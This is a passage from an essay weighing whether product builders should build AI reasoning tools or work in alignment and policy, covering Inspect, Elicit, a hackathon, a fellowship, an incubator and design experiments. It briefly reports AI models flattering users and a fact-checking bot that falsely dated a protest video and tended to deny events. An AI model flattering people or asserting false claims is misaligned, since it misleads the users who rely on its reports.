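All of these tools succeeded, and tools that nobody adopted are much harder to find, so these cases don't show how likely the next builder is to succeed. Wide use also doesn't prove that a tool reduces risk. An AI company can use Inspect to look for dangerous abilities or to find out which abilities to improve. Neuronpedia's value depends partly on whether the methods it supports turn out to be useful, and in one of the projects it hosts, simple techniques steered models better than a method that features heavily on the site.

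A successful tool can also reduce the number of jobs for builders. When Apollo adopted Inspect, it no longer needed engineers to develop a rival framework, and the same is true of any other organisation that adopts it. One excellent builder may therefore do a great deal of good without creating many openings for others. Some related work remains. METR has built its own platform on top of Inspect, and NIST, the US standards agency, has helped shape the features of Inspect Scout, a companion tool for reviewing transcripts. But once many builders have entered the field, the next one is unlikely to find an opportunity as good as Allaire's.

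Even popular tools can lack the money to pay their maintainers. UK AISI, METR and the US government's evaluators all use a shared collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Yet Arcadia Impact, which maintains the collection, asked donors in *Inspect Evals* for $50,000 to keep it going while it looked for steadier funding. A builder willing to maintain it might find that users need the work but nobody can offer a salary.

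Because Inspect's code is public, builders can test their fit before applying for anything. MATS found in interviews that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. An engineer who fixes several bugs in Inspect and discusses the fixes with its maintainers can start to earn that trust without leaving their job. A designer could do something similar by watching three researchers use Neuronpedia and proposing a better page.

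### Openings in government

Builders can enter public service through technical teams in government without first becoming policy experts. UK AISI is the clearest example. It placed 215 adverts on the 80,000 Hours board in the three years to March 2026, 71 of which asked for software engineering. All other public bodies together placed 171, 20 of which asked for software engineering. The board probably misses many ordinary government technology jobs, but most of the public-sector software engineering openings it lists as relevant to AI risk were at UK AISI.

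Some of the institute's work is hard to distinguish from building reasoning tools. In October, UK AISI (2026) released Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, decide which parts to examine more closely, and check their interpretation against the record. A product builder who wants to help people reach accurate conclusions could do that on an evaluation team, for users who need that help now.

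Most policy work, by contrast, requires knowing how government works. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS said many technically strong candidates lack this knowledge, for instance which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of it comes only from working in government. MATS interviewed fewer people in policy than in technical research, but BlueDot's employers agreed that someone leading policy work should have worked directly with government and know how to reach the right people.

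Other barriers have little to do with ability. As *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* explains, some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree, and many are in Washington or Brussels. At least a few governance fellowships have left places empty despite plenty of applications, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements. A builder who meets them may face less competition than the number of applicants suggests.

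The necessary experience does not always take long to acquire. The leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed thought one to three years in policy was plenty, and Todd says people can move into some policy roles within a couple of months. He may be right about junior posts, but BlueDot's employers were describing people who could lead the work. Technology fellowships such as Horizon's are meant to bridge that gap. Some engineers have moved into policy leadership. One Transluce staff member, for example, began as a machine learning engineer and went on to lead AI policy work in the White House, Congress and the Department of Defense.

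Product managers may find parts of policy work familiar. The people MATS interviewed wanted candidates who could explain technical matters to non-experts, work with people who disagreed with them and accept a partial win. A product manager who has persuaded several departments to agree on a launch has had some practice at this, though probably not across political parties.

Builders can also make demonstrations for officials, such as a mock-up that lets a legislator watch an AI agent break into a test computer. This uses product skill and doesn't require knowing how a committee drafts a bill. A demonstration's value depends on what the official does afterwards, so the builder would need a partner in policy who knows which decision is coming up and who will make it.

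Where builders live can therefore matter as much as their skills. An American product manager might spend a year in a congressional office and then be well placed for a policy job. An equally talented designer from Brazil would find many of those posts closed, but could offer the maintainers of Inspect or Neuronpedia an improvement right away.

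## What programmes for reasoning-tool builders have produced

Builders of reasoning tools can join dedicated programmes, but all of these are recent. A hackathon in early 2025, a fellowship that summer and an incubator in 2026 together offered places to roughly 80 people. The best-known product of these programmes is a bot that writes fact-checks on the social network X. Elicit is the best example of a tool with a longer record, but alignment researchers started it years before any of these programmes existed.

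| Programme | Length | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund and Elicit hackathon, 2025 | About 8 hours | About 40 | $10,000 shared by three winners |
| Future of Life Foundation fellowship, 2025 | 12 weeks | 30, by secondary accounts | $25,000 to $50,000 each |
| Surplus incubator, 2026 | 12 weeks | About 10 planned | $100,000 invested in each startup |

### From Ought to Elicit

Ought began as a nonprofit alignment research lab. In its early experiments, people tried to answer hard questions by splitting them into pieces, with each person seeing only a small part. If that worked, people might be able to check an AI system's reasoning one step at a time, even on problems too large for anyone to check as a whole. Ought applied the same idea to finding and summarising research papers with Elicit, which became a separate company in 2023.

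The company was still hiring engineers in 2026, but its work for drug companies has little to do with the dangers that led Ought to study alignment.

The argument for the product has changed too. In 2022 Ought said that records of step-by-step reasoning could help train safer models. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought and runs Elicit, gave a different reason in a speech that Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reproduces. He expected a chaotic few years in which people and organisations would make mistakes simply because they lacked time to think. They would use AI to help them decide anyway, so he wanted the tools to be good. Both arguments could be right, but if the product helps a drug company pick a better target, that is some evidence for only the newer one.

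It's hard to say whether or when these builders stopped working on alignment. Ought regarded its product as alignment work, and an alignment team can become a software company without anyone leaving.

Elicit offers a rough measure of how far ahead of the market altruistic builders can get. Google and OpenAI released "deep research" tools, which look for sources and write reports with citations, between December 2024 and February 2025. Ought was recruiting product builders for Elicit a little over two years earlier, a longer lead than the few weeks or months Forethought expects for the most commercially attractive tools. Some of that lead was worth little, because Elicit could do less with the much weaker language models of 2022. People also discuss Elicit because it survived, so it is a poor guide to the next project's chances.

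### Nine projects in eight hours

Manifund, which runs a funding platform for charitable projects, held the hackathon with Elicit in San Francisco. Three of the nine projects that the judges saw won prizes:

- Symphronesis finds places where commenters on LessWrong dispute a post, and highlights the disputed passages.
- Squaretable helps people make decisions. A language model suggests options, the factors that matter and a weight for each factor, and the app adds up a score for every option.
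- A fraud detector reads published papers and looks for errors serious enough to justify a retraction.

Squaretable won even though its builder, David Nachman, didn't seem to think the model's suggestions were very good. Austin Chen of Manifund praised its layout and colours. The organisers later admitted that live demonstrations favour flashiness over usability. The prizes are therefore fair evidence that the winners could design something appealing in a day, but not that it would help anyone make better decisions. In his speech, Stuhlmüller had asked how people would distinguish a tool that improves thinking from "a fun UI with knobs to play with".

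The fraud detector's makers, who came from Elicit, came closest to answering him by running it on 100 papers instead of showing one or two that it handled well. But a reader who tried it later found that it gave one paper a 90% retraction score while finding little else wrong with it, and soon got only error messages. False alarms matter a great deal for a tool like this. If one paper in a thousand deserves retraction, a detector that catches it but also wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag about 50 sound papers for every bad one.

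Ben Rachbach and William Saunders built a system that screens proposals on Manifund's platform and picks out those worth a closer look. Stuhlmüller said he needed it. Chen, who had tried to build something similar, wasn't impressed by the system's scores or its reasoning. The tool's judgements about grants weren't good enough, and a better interface wouldn't have improved them.

The clearest account of a project changing somebody's mind involves a set of instructions with no interface. Oliver Habryka, the sceptic of rapid growth in AI safety, wrote them to make GPT-4.5 argue with users instead of flattering them. One reader later gave the instructions to Claude and asked about the outline of a technical paper. Claude had approved the outline without the instructions, but with them it made criticisms that persuaded the reader to write the section differently. Another reader thought the instructions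 made Gemini's answers worse, and Habryka himself soon switched to a model for which they weren't much help. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some useful reasoning tools need very little product work and go out of date quickly.

The organisers listed an "unclear path to deployment" among the event's weaknesses. The fraud detector had the easiest path, since its makers already worked on a product for researchers, and Chen recalled some interest in adding it to Elicit. Most of the other projects would have needed someone to give up evenings or a job to continue them.

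The hackathon also recruited few newcomers. Teams from Elicit, the co-host, took two of the three prizes, and Manifund had hoped to discover more people outside its existing networks. One interested reader complained of never having heard about the event. Some guests had backgrounds in alignment, including the researcher Owain Evans and Saunders, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. They spent a day there, which doesn't show that reasoning tools were drawing people out of the field.

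### The fellowship and the first AI-written note

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start organisations meant to make advanced AI go well, gave people much longer to build. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025, with a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation invited both researchers and builders to the programme, which it described as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". Fellows would look for useful applications, make prototypes and present them to possible funders, and the foundation offered to support some of them afterwards.

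Secondary accounts report that the 30 fellows produced more than 25 projects. Most were probably built by one or two fellows over a few weeks, since there were almost as many projects as people. The total gives little idea of how many were still in use a year later.

The best-known project appeared on X, where a feature called Community Notes lets users write corrections to misleading posts. In July 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes too, although only people can vote on which ones the public sees. Nathan Young and a lead developer built a bot that wrote the first AI-generated note to win approval. People saw its notes more than 700,000 times in the first three weeks, according to Young's *World's First AI Community Note*. Secondary accounts list the bot among the fellowship's projects. Young's post doesn't mention the fellowship, but it thanks the foundation and, separately, the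 investor Jaan Tallinn for funding.

The bot starts with a post for which enough users have requested a note. One AI model searches the web and summarises what it finds, and another drafts the note. The bot then opens the page cited in the note and checks that it supports the claim, because language models often invent web addresses. Finally, it discards notes on jokes, notes that mostly agree with the post, and notes claiming that something didn't happen. Young added the last filter because the bot tended to deny events after seeing only a few search results. He called the bot "mediocre" even with all the filters.

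Approval on X is a harder test than a hackathon prize, because a note appears only if people who disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) also cites research in which posts with a visible note got fewer reposts and likes. One of the researchers said that notes work better the sooner they appear, and speed is an obvious strength of AI. This is the best evidence that anything from these programmes has done some good outside them. But fact-checking posts is very different from making the decisions that advocates of reasoning tools care about most, such as whether to release a dangerous AI model. The examples in Young's instructions to the bot concern a presidential golf outing and factory statistics from Uttar Pradesh.

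Young doubts that his team would have built the bot without its funders, but other people would have built one. By November 2025, the eight official AI note writers together wrote 5 to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It describes the people behind such accounts as "hobbyists and researchers".

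The money therefore probably brought AI-written notes forward by a few weeks at most. Young published his code, which may have helped some of the others. Still, the staff at X who allowed AI writers surely had more influence on what followed than whoever wrote the first note. A product builder who wants people to reason better on a large platform might do more good by working for the platform.

The case also weakens the idea that only commercial tools will get built without help. Once X allowed AI-written notes, volunteers and academics built tools to write them, and they did not need to expect a profit to do so.

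Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*, reports that the most prolific AI account submitted 1,143 notes in about 80 days, of which 174 (15%) were rated "helpful". The leading human had 105 of 443 (24%) rated helpful. This gap may not reflect quality, because most notes never get enough votes for a rating. CJR found that among notes that did, voters judged AI and human notes helpful about equally often.

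In October 2025 the same AI account drafted a note stating that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017, when the video was new. Voters never approved the draft, so X's voting system kept it off the video. But people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. The error spread because some users could see and copy drafts, which is a flaw for a product designer to fix.

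Secondary accounts also credit the fellowship with a research project, *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tests how language models influence people's political views. It compares the changes of opinion that a model causes with those in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens answer questions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. *DeliberationBench* argues that a similar pattern of changes is some reason to think the model informs people without manipulating them. Similarity wouldn't prove that anyone's views had become more accurate. But the test does address Forethought's worry about tools that mislead people on questions where nobody can check the answer, and designing it required research skills more than product skills.

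### Surplus and the case for founding something

Surplus, the newest programme, is meant to get its participants to start companies. Manifund runs it with Mox, the San Francisco workspace that hosted the hackathon. Austin Chen (2026), in *Surplus*, announced two weeks for finding ideas and co-founders and ten weeks of mentoring, from 27 July to 16 October. Surplus invests $100,000 in a company through a SAFE, a contract that turns into shares when the company next sells shares to investors. The contract values the company at no more than $2 million for this conversion, so Surplus gets at least 5% before the new investors' shares dilute its stake. For a single founder, $100,000 is about four months' pay at the bottom of METR's advertised range.

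Surplus looks for people who work fast, care obsessively about craft and do humble chores without being asked. It wants founders who care about existential risk but doesn't ask for a research record, which suits product builders who would struggle to impress the incubators and funders that expect one.

Only one of Surplus's three categories covers reasoning tools. The others are websites that explain important ideas to the public, and platforms for communities such as AI safety. A founder could spend the 12 weeks building a job board that helps alignment teams hire. Counting every participant as a recruit to reasoning tools would therefore exaggerate how many people the field has gained.

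Surplus also addresses whether builders should join an AI company or a safety organisation rather than start their own organisation. Chen agrees that Anthropic and METR are great places to work, but suggests that founding may still be better for people who enjoy independence, ship quickly and don't mind failing. It may also suit people with an idea they can't stop thinking about and that nobody else is pursuing well. He also thinks new organisations can counterbalance the leading AI companies, which are gathering much of the talent and money.

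None of this implies that reasoning tools are worth more than evaluations. Independence and speed are matters of personal fit, and would be just as useful to somebody starting an evaluation company. The counterweight argument is a good reason to avoid working for a leading AI company, but not to avoid METR, an independent organisation that checks on those companies. Only the point about neglected ideas can favour tools in particular, and whether it does depends on the idea. A builder who arrives without an idea and spends the first two weeks looking for one can't use that point to justify turning down an evaluation job.

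Surplus prefers for-profit companies because customers give quick feedback and founders can raise more money. It will consider a grant for a committed nonprofit, but promises to "try to argue you out of this". One commenter objected that about half of Surplus's examples are nonprofits or charitable projects inside companies. Sales show whether people want a product, but not whether a forecasting tool makes its users' beliefs more accurate. People may want the tool because it is convenient or because it tells them what they hoped to hear.

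Founders whose companies fail could still do useful work elsewhere. An earlier draft of the programme's page, Surplus' *A Software Incubator For Massive Public Good*, called the 12 weeks "a fantastic work test" and said that Manifund, Lightcone and many others would be excited to hire such people. If safety organisations do hire them, time spent building tools takes much less away from alignment than it seems to, because it may bring in people those organisations would never otherwise have met.

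Applications opened on 12 June and were due by 24 June. *Surplus, an Incubator for Public Good*, a later version of the page, kept 24 June as the deadline for priority review but allowed applications until 10 July. The founders were due to present their companies to investors and philanthropists on 16 October 2026. Even a company that impressed them has since had only a few weeks to find out whether users will stay.

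### Whom the programmes drew away

Participants' earlier jobs, where recorded, don't suggest a large loss to alignment work. Young spent five years running an unsuccessful web development business, then moved between civil service and nonprofit jobs, with a spell of unemployment. His time in government might have helped him enter policy, where employers struggle to find experienced people, but he doesn't mention having that option. The prizewinners from Elicit were already building reasoning tools.

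Surplus's rules also make it easier to recruit people who weren't already working on alignment. It accepts students, provided they take leave in the autumn, and can arrange visas for founders from abroad. The Brazilian designer who can't take a government post in Washington could apply. When Chen announced the programme, a software developer at a global health organisation asked whether the programme's startups could use volunteers. That developer could spend some evenings helping to build a fact-checker without taking any time away from alignment or policy work.

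Forty people at the hackathon for a day, 30 fellows for 12 weeks and ten founders for 12 weeks add up to roughly nine to ten years of full-time work. The AI safety field has about 1,100 full-time people, so even if every participant had come straight from an alignment team, the programmes themselves would have taken less than 1% of the field's work for one year.

The same calculation is a reason not to expect too much from the results. Ten people working for a year might easily produce one modest success and many abandoned prototypes.

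What participants do afterwards matters more than the time they spend in the programmes. If five alignment researchers moved permanently into tools after one of these programmes, alignment would lose more working time within two years than all three programmes used. Alignment could also gain working time if a fellow from ordinary software went on to run evaluations. To judge the effect, the programmes would have to record where participants came from, which offers they turned down and where they were working a year or more later.

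Programmes would also need a comparison group, such as the applicants a fellowship almost accepted. If ten of 30 fellows were building reasoning tools a year later, and so were seven of 30 applicants who had narrowly missed a place, the fellowship would have added about three builders to the field, not ten. If two of those three had turned down evaluation jobs to stay in tools, much of the gain to tools would have been a loss to alignment. Even three might be an overestimate, because the accepted applicants were presumably a little more determined to begin with.

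Organisers could start by asking every applicant what they will do if they don't get a place, and checking a year later whether they did it.

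## Whether product and design skill still counts when AI writes the software

Squaretable, one of the hackathon's prizewinners, looked good but gave advice that its own builder seemed to doubt. Product builders do more good if their skill makes people's conclusions more accurate than if it only makes a tool pleasant to use. Researchers can test whether it improves accuracy by giving everyone the same AI model and changing only its instructions or what appears on the screen.

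Builders also add less if AI can do their work. AI agents now write very large programs, so the case for having product builders work on reasoning tools depends more and more on their skills other than coding.

### Same model, different design

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of flights in operation on a given day, with help from an AI assistant. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster (an unusually accurate human forecaster). Another group used the same model in the same chat window, but instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. When the assistants forecast without human help, the second was much less accurate. It overestimated the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean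 by 471%, compared with 20% for the first.

Yet people who used the bad assistant did about as well. Their errors were 28% smaller than a control group's, compared with 24% smaller for people who used the good assistant, and the difference between the two wasn't significant. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast, so comparisons with that group don't show what good design adds.

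One question may have hidden a real difference between the assistants. It was about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which some people seem to have confused with the price of bitcoin. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a significant gap. But the researchers decided to drop the question only after they saw the data. Even if they were right to drop it, the gap is between a careful prompt and a deliberately harmful one, so a builder who improves an ordinary prompt would probably gain less.

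In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interface changes that they hoped would make people think about an AI's advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or commit to an answer first.

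When the advice was wrong, people who were shown it immediately chose the AI's ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced one of the obstacles. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% without an obstacle to 27% with one, but it was 49% among people with no AI. The obstacles helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than others.

Over all the questions, however, accuracy hardly changed, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with obstacles. The averages suggest that the obstacles lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the obstacles would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time, though this threshold is rough because it depends on small differences. Obstacles could still be worthwhile where one kind of mistake, such as approving the release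 of a dangerous model, is far worse than another.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that a similar idea, asking users to consider "what if" questions, didn't significantly change their accuracy in AI-assisted writing.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a design that made people more accurate. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, paid online workers to check sentences written by AI, and showed separate groups different parts of one fact-checking model's output. On the 280 sentences where the model was least sure, unaided workers got 69.3% right, while those who saw only the model's search results and selected quotations got 73.3% right. No other format produced a significant gain. Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict got 84 to 86% right when the model was right, but did worse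 than unaided workers when it was wrong.

The best design was the full product with its most impressive parts removed, which few designers would have guessed without a trial. Its search results and quotations no longer helped when the researchers returned to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Showing everything, including the model's confidence, made workers less accurate than they were alone.

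Other formats mainly make people agree with the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was again right 75% of the time. From the first to the last, correct acceptances rose from 50.8% to 58.0% of all decisions, and mistaken ones rose from 14.1% to 16.1%. Overall accuracy rose about five points to 66.9%, below the 75% people would have scored by accepting all the advice.

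*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of having people help answer the questions GPT-5 mini was least sure about. The first showed people the model's two likeliest answers. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions, but they didn't get significantly better at catching the model's mistakes. The second split each question into parts and asked people about the parts the model was unsure of. This added 25 points on questions about long passages and 10 on looking up facts, but nothing on detecting deception, which is worrying if the tool's own model might be misaligned.

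Users' opinions are a poor guide to which design to choose. In the carbohydrate experiment, people found the obstacles more complicated, and those who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, gave 30 people an assistant that asked questions and never supplied an answer. They rated it 1 or 2 out of 10. The assistant may have led more people to reason with the AI, since 30% of them did so, compared with 21% of people using ordinary assistants. But those who would otherwise have copied an AI's forecasts did no better than people without AI. The pilot was small and used a weak model, so it can't establish whether such an assistant is a good idea.

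In these trials, design usually changed how much people relied on the AI, and sometimes made them a few points more accurate. An engineer or designer from consumer apps may have spent years learning to keep users happy, and so would be tempted to choose the version users like over the one that makes them most accurate. Finding the most accurate version requires measuring accuracy, which takes some research skill.

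Designers who can run a controlled trial could also be useful in alignment. Jain and colleagues were studying how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which they call fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction. Ought's recruiting post didn't mention this alternative to working on reasoning tools.

### What people still do when AI writes the code

Skill at writing code is losing value quickly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner says one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, moved about 535,000 lines of code to a new programming language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did most of that work with a team's support and estimated it would once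 have taken a team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, less than half of METR's lowest advertised salary.

Anthropic's engineers work in a similar way, increasingly directing and reviewing code instead of writing it line by line. In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae covered, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Sumner and GitHub each started with a working program, which showed what the new one had to do. Nobody has an earlier version of a tool that a minister could use to find out how likely a new AI model is to be dangerous. The rewrites are strong evidence that code has become easy to produce, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can decide what such a tool should do.

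Forecasting bots are a closer comparison, because their builders have to work out what makes an answer good. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 builders whose bots had won prizes in recent tournaments. Two had no previous coding experience, and both their bots finished in the top 30.

Elaborate designs often failed. One builder, a former professional forecaster, combined 54 predictions for each question and still had one of the less competitive bots in the group. Another, who finished in the top five, found that complicated designs did worse than letting the model work on its own. This builder focused on getting the bot to look for unusual evidence. To forecast a number shown on a website, the bot counted the dots on a map and found that the page dated from 2022 and that its author had since changed jobs. It concluded that nobody was likely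 to update the map.

Much of the remaining work was checking. One team spent perhaps half its development time reading logs, and the top-five builder's bot produced 10 megabytes of them per prediction. Testing a bot on 100 old questions cost another builder about $100. These tests can also mislead, because the bot may find a page edited after the event.

Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, found in 2025 that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. One of its own bots, which did a single search and combined five forecasts, came second. The best outside entries came from hobbyists and students, who finished just ahead of startups. After a later tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concluded that once everyone uses a leading model, what builders add around it makes a much larger difference. Both findings can be true, since builders'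 own work can only set them apart if their models are equally good.

In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026*, builders recommended simple systems and said that finding and interpreting information limited their accuracy. In that season's tournament, Metaculus counted 111 bots from outside makers competing for $50,000, an average of about $450 per bot.

The tournaments suggest that neither coding experience nor a company's resources help a builder much in making an accurate forecasting bot. They don't test whether a builder can win over users, because the bots forecast alone and nobody has to understand or trust them.

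### When development effort stops being scarce

The shortage of development effort that *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes may not last. Forethought expects AI to do more of that work, including product design, experiments and even decisions about what to build. An organisation with enough computing power could then produce strong tools quickly.

If AI writes the software, the hard part would be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools' answers are true. Developers can score forecasts once events have happened, but they have no similar test for whether a philosophical argument clarifies an issue. If they train a model on what people find helpful, it may learn to be persuasive. People can judge the answers themselves, but their time becomes a larger share of the cost as AI makes everything else cheaper.

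If Forethought is right, product builders are especially useful only while useful tools are possible but AI can't yet design them well. The length of that period matters more to builders than the current shortage. Someone who needs a year to find users may reach them just as a company with far more computing power releases a better product.

Several things Forethought recommends doing now would also suit people without much product skill. They could record how researchers discuss their work, since AI can't speed up those conversations and future tools may need the data. Small organisations with good incentives could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may take fewer resources than building their own. For an engineer, this would be much like METR's work, but on a different subject.

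The strongest case for product builders is that they can get people to adopt a tool, but a good marketer could also win lasting trust for a mediocre one. Forethought answers that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and that people who worry about this shouldn't leave it to others. That's a good reason to promote an accurate tool early, but only if its makers have checked that it is accurate.

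### Finnveden's test of lasting work

Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's 2024 essay on reasoning tools, proposed two conditions for avoiding work that soon becomes pointless. A project should address a problem that more computing power won't solve by default, and that industry doesn't already have strong reasons to work on. The first condition comes from the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the idea that methods that exploit more computation tend to beat those that build in human knowledge.

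Finnveden's examples include using AI to write and resolve many forecasting questions, and running experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. The questions become more useful as computing power grows because developers can train and test models on them. The experiments study people, so their results won't go out of date when a new model is released.

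Many features of current tools would fail the test. Nathan Young's fact-checking bot has to check its own links, a step that a more reliable model wouldn't need. A forecasting product for financial traders fails the second condition. Finnveden also thought that tools for highly structured literature reviews, such as finding and combining medical trials, were too narrow to speed up strategic thinking much, and Elicit's original business was fairly close to this.

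Results about people can go out of date too. Jain and colleagues' best format stopped helping once the workers had more practice, so a designer may have to repeat the experiment for each new group of users. The skill of running these experiments therefore stays useful longer than any particular result.

Finnveden allowed that some short-lived projects could be worthwhile. An early demonstration could persuade AI companies and governments to invest in better tools, even if nobody used the original software a year later. Product builders might be very good at making such demonstrations. But Finnveden wasn't sure the demonstrations would convince anyone who already had a general impression of how capable AI was.

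### Who becomes easier to replace

In 2026, the incubator Surplus told applicants that language models "still fail at" product taste, visual design, distribution, sales and marketing. It was explaining why anyone should join an incubator when AI makes coding so easy, and it offers founders help with those skills. It gave no test results, so the claim is an experienced builder's opinion and also part of a sales pitch.

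Oliver Habryka broadly agreed in a conversation with Chen shortly before Surplus opened. He doubted that people with only ideas would take over the software industry, because somebody still has to talk to users, make repeated changes and do a lot of tedious work.

In the same conversation, Chen said that people who once had to put up with a problem can now build a solution themselves, and he wondered whether the essayist Gwern might make a good founder. This ability to build is encouraging for AI safety but less so for product builders, because an alignment researcher who needs a better way to read transcripts may no longer have to recruit an engineer. It also strengthens OscarD's argument for handing interfaces to someone else, since a person who understands AI risk can ask an AI for a prototype and correct it immediately.

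If AI makes software easier to build, other product skills could become more valuable. When ten teams can each build a decent forecasting tool in a week, officials will have more trouble choosing one, and a team that knows how the officials' department works will have an advantage. Few consumer-app designers know this, though they may be better than most researchers at learning it.

AI also writes code for alignment researchers, so a builder's choice of field depends on whether their advantage shrinks more in one field than in the other. In the earlier example, an average person adds 100 units of good in alignment and 60 in tools, and an engineer has a fit of 1 in alignment and 2 in tools. Suppose this engineer codes 1.6 times as well as the usual recruit in either field, and has 1.25 times the usual product judgement and 0.625 times the usual research judgement. Multiplying coding by the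 relevant judgement gives the original fits. The table shows what happens if AI makes the engineer and the usual recruit equally good at some of these skills.

| Skills that AI makes equal | Good done in tools | Good done in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 |
| Coding | 75 | 62.5 |
| Coding and product judgement | 60 | 62.5 |
| Coding and research judgement | 75 | 100 |
| All three | 60 | 100 |

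If AI equalises only coding, the engineer should still build tools, because their coding advantage disappears from both fields. If it also equalises either product or research judgement, alignment becomes the better choice, because the engineer loses an advantage in the first or a handicap in the second. The numbers are invented, and automation would also change how much good an average person does in each field. But the example shows why it isn't enough to argue that AI will automate alignment research too. If AI removes every difference in skill, fit stops mattering and people should go wherever an extra person is most valuable.

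The evidence doesn't clearly show whether product judgement or research judgement will stay useful for longer. Machine learning experiments often produce a number that AI can try to improve, so AI may learn to run them before it learns what a minister needs. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast for AI research is consistent with this. Other research is harder to check, including much of alignment theory and decisions about whether an evaluation measured the right thing. Product work varies too. An AI can compare sign-up rates for a thousand page designs, but it has to wait months to learn whether a forecast improved a government decision.

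Ordinary human judgement already adds little to AI on some tasks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, people were right and GPT-5 mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and combining their answers with the model's raised accuracy by just 0.4 points. Those people weren't alignment researchers or experienced designers, who might add more. Still, builders have a reason to doubt that their judgement will remain useful just because it is human.

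If AI made people equal in everything except product judgement, a builder would need about 1.7 times the usual recruit's product judgement to do more good in tools, given the same values for the two fields. Nothing in the design trials suggests that better interfaces make people's answers that much more accurate. Getting more people to use a tool could make a bigger difference. A builder who persuaded twice as many officials as the usual recruit to use an accurate forecasting tool could pass that threshold without making its forecasts more accurate.

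## What different funders can pay for

Money is easier to redirect than skill, so a funder has a comparative advantage in reasoning tools only if something prevents it from funding alignment and policy work, or if it is unusually good at choosing or supporting tools. The table lists the most likely sources of this advantage. Charters vary, so the rows on mandates describe the usual case.

| Source of advantage | Alignment grants | Policy grants |
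|---|---|---|
| US law on private foundations | Allowed | Allowed, unless earmarked for lobbying |
| Science mandate | Usually allowed | Mostly limited to research |
| Journalism or free-speech mandate | Mostly blocked | Allowed if they concern the press or speech |
| Democracy mandate | Mostly blocked | Often allowed |
| Worry about reputation | Seldom blocked | Campaigns sometimes blocked |
| Skill in judging products | Not blocked | Not blocked |
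| Willingness to own shares | Not blocked | Not blocked |

### Legal limits

Under Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, a US private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, owes a 20% tax on any money it spends on lobbying. A manager who knowingly approved the spending owes another 5%.

This blocks less policy work than it seems to. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation can generally give unrestricted money to a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, it can also support a project that includes some lobbying, up to the cost of the project's other work. If a think tank budgets $800,000 for a project, including $200,000 for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $600,000 that year. Individual donors can pay for lobbying directly if they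 give up the tax deduction.

The same law can make reasoning tools harder to fund. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* also lists as taxable grants to individuals for study and similar purposes, and grants to most organisations that aren't public charities, unless the foundation meets extra requirements. A foundation may therefore find it easier to fund a think tank that lobbies than a two-person startup.

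### Mandates

Funders with a science mandate can usually fund alignment research. Schmidt Sciences, which mainly funds academic research, was among the backers who committed more than $30 million to an alignment lab in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Foundations with broader missions can also support this work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the Packard and McGovern foundations among the backers of a safety research fund worth over $10 million.

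A journalism funder can more plausibly say that its options are restricted, since it probably can't pay for interpretability research, but it can pay for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was one of the larger recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), at $783,000. A journalism funder who wants to reduce AI risk should therefore compare funding a fact-checking tool with funding more reporters to cover AI.

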